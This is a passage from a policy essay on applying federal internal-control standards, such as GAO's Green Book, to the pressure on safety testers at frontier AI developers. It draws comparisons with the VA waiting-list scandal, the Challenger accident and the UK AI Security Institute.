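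None of the four layers covers staff pay, workload or launch dates. They roughly match the parts of COSO's framework on control activities, monitoring and board oversight, but none of them matches principle 5. A company could put all four in place and still tie its head of product's pay to meeting a fixed launch date. Under COSO's rules, failing that one principle would make the company's whole system of control ineffective, however well its monitoring worked.

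The accord could still help indirectly. An internal team might report that controls were failing because testers had too little time, and the directors' committee could then order the company to fix the cause. The companies also agreed to meet and develop common standards, which could include rules on pressure. But the accord leaves much to each company. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor and no single testing method. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) adds that it has no formal enforcement mechanism.

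### What the companies have done since

Anthropic had begun to arrange outside evaluation before the accord. On 18 September, it announced that Accenture, a consulting company, would place evaluators inside Anthropic (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that there was no settled way to fund independent evaluation. It said that pooled or government money would be better than paying the evaluator itself (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026).

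Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. This applies the banking principle to outsiders, though Anthropic's own safety staff may still own its shares. On 15 October, the company gave a team from METR access similar to an employee's. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received office space and access to internal tools. They may publish assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, which would seem to let METR write about any rushed testing it found.

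OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its four assessors. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said their work also supports its commitments under the accord. The assessors will examine its models' behaviour, its monitoring and its safeguards. None of the published assignments concerns staff pay or workloads at OpenAI. Apollo will write a report on "training incentives", but these are the rewards that shape a model's behaviour during training.

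OpenAI's terms could also make it harder to report pressure on staff. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi quotes Apollo's conditions. OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, but Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. An assessor could verify a test date from company records, but it would be hard to confirm that a tester was afraid to ask for more time without her help.

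Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can choose which employees Apollo speaks to. An assessor who wanted to know about pressure would need to choose the employees herself, since managers may not select the people most likely to complain. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised.

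Outside evaluators can also have too little time. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in spent six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Apollo will have four months for its new assessment, far longer than it had with GPT-6 Astra.

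Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, announced in September that he was joining the OpenAI board's Safety and Security Committee, which predates the accord. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that outsiders should judge OpenAI by behaviour and results they can verify. The committee could ask for evidence like that in the worked assessment, such as how much time testers requested and how much they got.

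A court may be the first to examine the subject. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as alleging that the company's internal culture "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety". This is one side's claim, but litigation can bring out documents about targets and workloads that a company would not publish voluntarily.

The six signatories met Trump administration officials again on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that they agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. They committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have their board committees review compliance by the same date. None of the announced milestones covers staff pay or workload, but a company could include a rule on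 testing time in its minimum standards.

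## How far the comparison with public bodies holds

GAO wrote the Green Book for federal agencies. GAO's web page *The Green Book* lists other bodies that may adopt the standard, including state and local agencies and nonprofit organisations, but doesn't mention companies. The guidance on pressure could still suit a company, because GAO adapted the standard from COSO's framework, which companies use. A frontier developer that adopted the Green Book would mainly lack the outside checks that a federal agency has, such as a law that makes the standard compulsory and auditors the agency did not choose.

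### Accountability to a forum

Accountability requires an organisation to do more than publish information. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a manager, a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences ranging from bad publicity to a fine or a veto.

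By this definition, a system card does not make a developer accountable, because it is addressed to the public at large and no reader can demand an answer. An executive who reports to a board's safety committee is accountable if the committee can question her and act on what it hears. Bovens also counts obligations organisations take on voluntarily, so a promise to admit outside assessors can create some accountability. But assessors who can only publish their findings depend on others to act on them. Public audit offices have the same weakness. Bovens points out that they can expose mismanagement but usually have to leave enforcement to parliament. No legislature routinely takes up the findings of an AI company's assessors, though customers and investors may react.

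Bovens describes another difficulty, the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders can't tell whom to blame. In a rushed launch, an executive may choose the date, a manager may refuse a request for more testers, and a tester may then drop a test. Punishing only the tester would penalise the person with the least control over the schedule. Bovens thinks it fairest to judge people by their own contributions, but a company can do that only if it records who set the date and who refused the request. Holding the most senior executive responsible for everything is simpler, and gives her a reason to ask about pressure on the staff below her.

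### An agency and a developer compared

The table sets a typical US federal agency beside a frontier developer.

| | Federal agency | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Congress sets it by law | The company chooses it, within the law |
| Oversight body | The President and Congress | A board of directors |
| Pay | Salary and limited cash awards | Salary, bonuses and often large equity stakes |
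| Legal duty | Yearly report on its internal controls | Yearly assessment of financial controls, if listed |
| Outside audit | GAO and usually an inspector general | Financial auditors, and safety assessors the company selects |
| Disclosure | Reports to Congress, and records the public can request | System cards, safety frameworks and, if listed, financial filings |
| Whistleblowers | Legal protection for staff who contact an inspector general | Protection for some reports, depending on the law that applies |
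| Who bears the harm | Mainly the public | Shareholders, customers and the public |

A developer is freer than an agency to relieve pressure on its staff. It can hire more testers without asking Congress for money, and it can postpone a launch, whereas a public hospital can't stop treating patients because its staff are busy. But the developer may lose customers over a delay. Its board normally answers to shareholders, who share in that loss, while members of Congress answer to voters, some of whom depend on the agency's work.

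Public officials and AI developers' staff differ in how they are paid as well as how much. A career senior executive in the federal government can normally receive a performance award of 5% to 20% of salary, or at most $40,000 on a salary of $200,000. Federal law also generally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own financial interests. An official with a large holding in a drug company could not review its drug, but a safety tester may own shares in the developer whose model she is testing.

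The legal duty is broader for agencies too. Under the Federal Managers' Financial Integrity Act of 1982, the head of each agency must evaluate its controls every year. The head must then send the President and Congress either a statement that the controls are adequate or a report on their weaknesses, with a schedule for fixing them. The Office of Management and Budget's *OMB Circular No. A-123, Management's Responsibility for Internal Control* (2026) applies this duty to an agency's operations as well as its finances. No American law requires an AI developer to make a similar statement about whether its safety testers had enough time. A developer that releases several models a year would need to make one for each launch, because a yearly statement would come too late.

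An agency's staff can take a complaint to its inspector general, an independent investigator within the agency. The law requires inspectors general to protect the identity of employees who complain, and bans reprisals. California's frontier AI law protects employees who assess or manage serious safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. Because large developers must follow their own published frameworks, a tester could probably report that her company had skipped tests it had promised to run. A complaint that she had only half the time she needed might not be protected.

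The harm from a rushed test may fall on people who have no connection with the company. The Office of Management and Budget tells agencies that a control should not cost more than the event it is meant to prevent, and lets management define the cost of that event. This advice could mislead a developer that counts only its own losses. In a hypothetical example, a delay costs the company $50 million and lowers the chance of a serious accident by one percentage point. If the accident would cost the company $1 billion and everyone else $20 billion, the delay reduces expected losses by $10 million for the company and $210 million for society as a whole. The company would launch on time because the delay costs it more than it saves. An agency could also overlook losses to others, but its purpose is to serve the people who would be harmed.

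### How oversight can displace expert judgement

Government oversight can also create pressure of its own. Romzek and Dubnick (1987), in *Accountability in the Public Sector*, set out four types of accountability to explain the loss of the space shuttle Challenger:

- In bureaucratic accountability, staff follow rules and the orders of their superiors.
- In legal accountability, an outside body such as a court or legislature enforces obligations.
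- In professional accountability, managers defer to experts, who answer for their work to professional standards.
- In political accountability, an agency responds to politicians, the public and others whose support it needs.

Each type of accountability can be legitimate, but they can conflict. Romzek and Dubnick argued that NASA's strength in the 1960s was its reliance on professional accountability, and that its later efforts to meet political and bureaucratic demands distracted it from professional standards. The night before the Challenger launch, managers with a customer to satisfy overrode the engineers' advice. Romzek and Dubnick thought the official inquiry had concentrated too narrowly on technical and managerial causes. They also warned that the reforms after the accident could make NASA's problems worse by moving the agency even further from professional accountability.

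A frontier developer faces similar demands from investors, customers and its own executives. If it responded to safety concerns by adding forms and approvals, testers might have less time to test. If four testers each spent one day a week on paperwork, the team would lose almost as much working time as if one of them had left. Professional accountability is harder to establish in AI safety than in engineering because AI safety has no licensing body and testers have few agreed standards to cite when a manager disagrees with them.

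The argument is an interpretation of one accident. Some rules also support expert judgement. The officials who approved Challenger's launch did not know that engineers had objected. A strict rule requiring every such objection to reach the final decision-maker would have been bureaucratic, but would have given the engineers more influence. A developer could therefore judge a proposed control partly by whether it helps testers' findings reach decision-makers.

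### The veterans' waiting lists

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs hospitals for US military veterans. In 2014 it had nearly all the formal oversight listed in the table, including an inspector general, yearly reporting and several congressional committees. It also aimed to see patients within 14 days of the date they wanted. This goal was part of employees' performance contracts, and managers considered waiting times when deciding on awards.

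Staff could hide a long wait by entering a false date for when the veteran wanted to be seen. Suppose a veteran called on 1 March and wanted to see a doctor as soon as possible, but the first free appointment was on 10 April. The true wait was 40 days. If the scheduler recorded 10 April as the date the veteran wanted, the computer showed a wait of zero.

The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014) examined the hospital system in Phoenix, Arizona, where the scandal began. Investigators searched more than a million emails and interviewed 79 employees involved in scheduling. Thirty said they had entered the wrong date, which produced false waits of zero days. Eleven said they had "fixed" appointments with waits of more than 14 days, or had been told to. Staff also commonly kept printed patient details in a desk,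 sometimes for weeks, before booking an appointment or adding the patient to the official list.

In April 2014, about 1,400 veterans were on the official waiting list for a primary care appointment. The investigators found more than 3,500 others who were waiting but not on the list, so it left out about 70% of the people it should have included. The hospital's director had made faster access to primary care her "Wildly Important Goal", but the improvements she claimed were inaccurate or unsupported. An earlier inspector general's report had found that such manipulation let the hospital appear to meet the department's measures of quality, according to PSNet's *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014), a summary on a federal patient-safety website.

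A whistleblower had alleged that 40 veterans died while waiting for care. The investigators found 40 patients who had died while on the official waiting list. They reviewed the records of 3,409 patients and identified 28 with clinically significant delays in care, six of whom had died. They could not conclude that the delays had caused any deaths.

The yearly assurance process failed in May 2013, when a senior official in Washington waived the requirement for hospital directors to certify that they were following the scheduling rules. Regional officials had reported in January 2012, and again that May, that Phoenix was breaking those rules. By August 2014, the inspector general had opened investigations at 93 sites and confirmed that manipulation was widespread.

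It is harder to say how much the awards contributed. In a statement at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing, a committee chairman referred to allegations that hospital leaders kept secret lists to secure their own bonuses. The inspector general's findings support the broader claim that staff falsified dates to make the hospital appear to meet a target it could not meet. A scheduler who followed her manager's instructions may have had no bonus at stake. Modest government awards therefore don't guarantee honest reporting, and a developer that cut its launch bonuses could still have the same problem if managers kept demanding results that staff couldn't deliver.

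The VA and Congress changed both the rewards and the workload. After the inspector general's interim report, the acting secretary removed the 14-day goal from performance contracts. In August 2014, President Obama signed a law that barred the department from using scheduling and waiting-time measures in performance evaluations or decisions about awards. The Department of Veterans Affairs (2020) reported reviewing 88,000 performance plans and changing 13,000 of them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Veterans Access, Choice, and Accountability* (2015), the law also set penalties for knowingly falsifying data, limited bonuses, and provided $10 billion for care from outside providers. Without the outside care, removing the goal would have given staff less reason to lie but left veterans waiting as long as before.

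The department no longer rewarded staff for short waiting times, but it still measured the times and also began to publish them. A developer could likewise record how long each test took and report the figures to its board without paying anyone to keep them low.

### Strain at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute is a closer comparison, because its staff test the same frontier models as the developers' own safety teams. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of the Institute's experts trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax. The Institute has no product to sell, and it promises applicants that they can do research "without product pressure".

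Some of its staff were nevertheless under severe strain. In September 2026, the Financial Times reported that several employees had taken sick leave because of stress and were receiving psychological support, according to a summary by the Ukrainian outlet Babel. Four other people told the newspaper that tight deadlines for testing models were affecting staff. Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления*, a Russian summary of the same report, adds that fears about AI's growing abilities had also lowered morale and led to burnout. A former employee said that believing you are working on the world's most important problem can make a workplace very stressful and sometimes toxic.

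The sources were anonymous, and their accounts don't separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the fears, or show that the strain caused anyone to miss a dangerous ability. They are still good evidence that safety testers can face excessive pressure even without a launch bonus, equity or a commercial employer.

Lack of money is probably not the main explanation. The British government has backed the Institute with £360 million, while its American counterpart will receive about $10 million in 2026, according to News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Developers set the Institute's most important deadline, because they decide when to share a model and when to launch it. The Institute published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model in April 2026. It had probably started testing before the announcement, but its findings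 would have been less useful to security experts if it had published them a month later.

GAO's two suggested remedies, rebalancing workloads and adding resources, would only partly help the Institute. Its managers could rotate staff between urgent tests and longer projects, but a new employee can't test a model before the developer provides it. The Institute would also need a minimum period of access to each model, which would require the developers' agreement or a law.

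### The dispute over the Green Book's authority

Even within the US government, officials disagree about how much weight GAO's standards should carry. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issues the guidelines agencies follow when evaluating their controls. In March 2026 its director, Russell Vought, replaced the old guidelines and wrote that they had "overly deferred" to bodies such as GAO, whose views do not bind the executive branch. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, the change left the Green Book as a reference point but not binding guidance.

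The law supports Vought's position less than he suggests in his letter. Nextgov/FCW's *Vought takes aim at GAO in new guidance* (2026) explains that the 1982 act requires agencies to have controls in line with standards set by the head of GAO, and requires OMB to consult GAO when it writes its guidelines. A White House circular cannot repeal these requirements. GAO replied to Vought that, by law, it shares responsibility for internal control with OMB.

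Part of the disagreement is about the recommendations GAO makes after an audit, which agencies may reject. Lawyers at the Office of Management and Budget (2025) complained that these recommendations routinely replaced the President's policy views with GAO's. That objection is reasonable for some recommendations, but it does not apply to a standard that Congress told GAO to write.

The immediate effect on the rules about pressure may be small, because the new circular lists 17 principles that closely match GAO's, including the one on holding people accountable for their control responsibilities. But GAO's advice about excessive pressure appears in the guidance under that principle, and an agency that regards GAO's views as optional has less reason to follow that advice.

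Even before this dispute, GAO relied mostly on persuasion because it cannot fine an agency or dismiss its head. *OMB's Latest Attempt to Sideline GAO*, from POGO, an advocacy group that supports stronger oversight, reports that Congress and agencies fully addressed 71% of GAO's recommendations and other proposals between 2011 and March 2025. Nearly 5,300 recommendations remained open. The 71% figure suggests that an auditor without powers of punishment can have a lot of influence when a legislature supports it, as Congress can by holding hearings and attaching conditions to an agency's budget. The figure does not show how many of the difficult recommendations agencies accepted.

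The Pentagon eliminated about 78,000 civilian jobs in 2025, roughly a tenth of the total. Noury, a reporter for Military Times, wrote that GAO found the department had no plan to review the effects and so lacked a clear picture of workload. The law had required an analysis before the cuts, so a legal duty to consider workload did not ensure that managers did so. But GAO was able to discover and publish the omission, and a Pentagon official said the department was evaluating the findings. If a frontier developer halved its testing team without considering the effects, outsiders might never find out.

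### The case for borrowing the standard anyway

These failures are evidence that a standard is not enough, but they don't show that it is useless. In Phoenix, the inspector general could report specific violations because the department had written scheduling rules. Without a written rule about testing time, a developer and its critics can argue indefinitely about whether a week was enough. A standard also makes it easier for a tester to object. Her manager may think she is slow or uncommitted if she says she needs three more weeks, but if the company has promised to evaluate excessive pressure, she is asking him to do something he already has a duty to do.

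Adopting the guidance would also take little effort. A publicly traded developer probably uses COSO's framework for its financial controls already, and GAO's version adds plain advice about workload that managers can apply to testing. Companies that say they are developing AI to benefit humanity have another reason to accept a standard written for public servants.

The main danger is false reassurance. A developer could announce that it followed the federal government's standard when neither GAO nor an inspector general had checked its compliance. It could also adopt the parts of the standard that produce documents and ignore those that might delay a launch. A developer that makes such an announcement should therefore say who checks its compliance and what happens if it doesn't comply.

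A developer can assess the pressure on its staff and adjust workloads without anyone else's permission. Before each launch, someone with no stake in the launch date could check whether testers had enough time, and executives could then move the date, add testers or reduce the scope of the release. Executives could also remove launch dates from the performance reviews of anyone who controls testing, much as the VA removed its 14-day goal.

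Other parts of the system need an authority outside the company. Assessors whose access depends on the company's consent may hesitate to criticise it, so a dependable audit requires a legal right to see records and interview staff in private. Employees need protection that their employer can't withdraw. A minimum period for testing each model has to be a rule for every developer, or it will put the more careful companies at a disadvantage. An outside authority is better placed to take account of harm to people who are neither customers nor shareholders.

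Chief executives could begin by voluntarily signing an assurance statement for each launch. It would confirm that the testers had the time their plan required, or list any testing they had left out and when they would finish it. At a listed company, securities law would provide some enforcement, because executives can be liable for false statements that matter to investors. A private company would need a regulator that could check the statement against the company's records and penalise a false one. In either case, somebody outside management should hold the power to waive the statement, because a VA official waived certification in 2013 just as regional officials were reporting that Phoenix had broken the rules.
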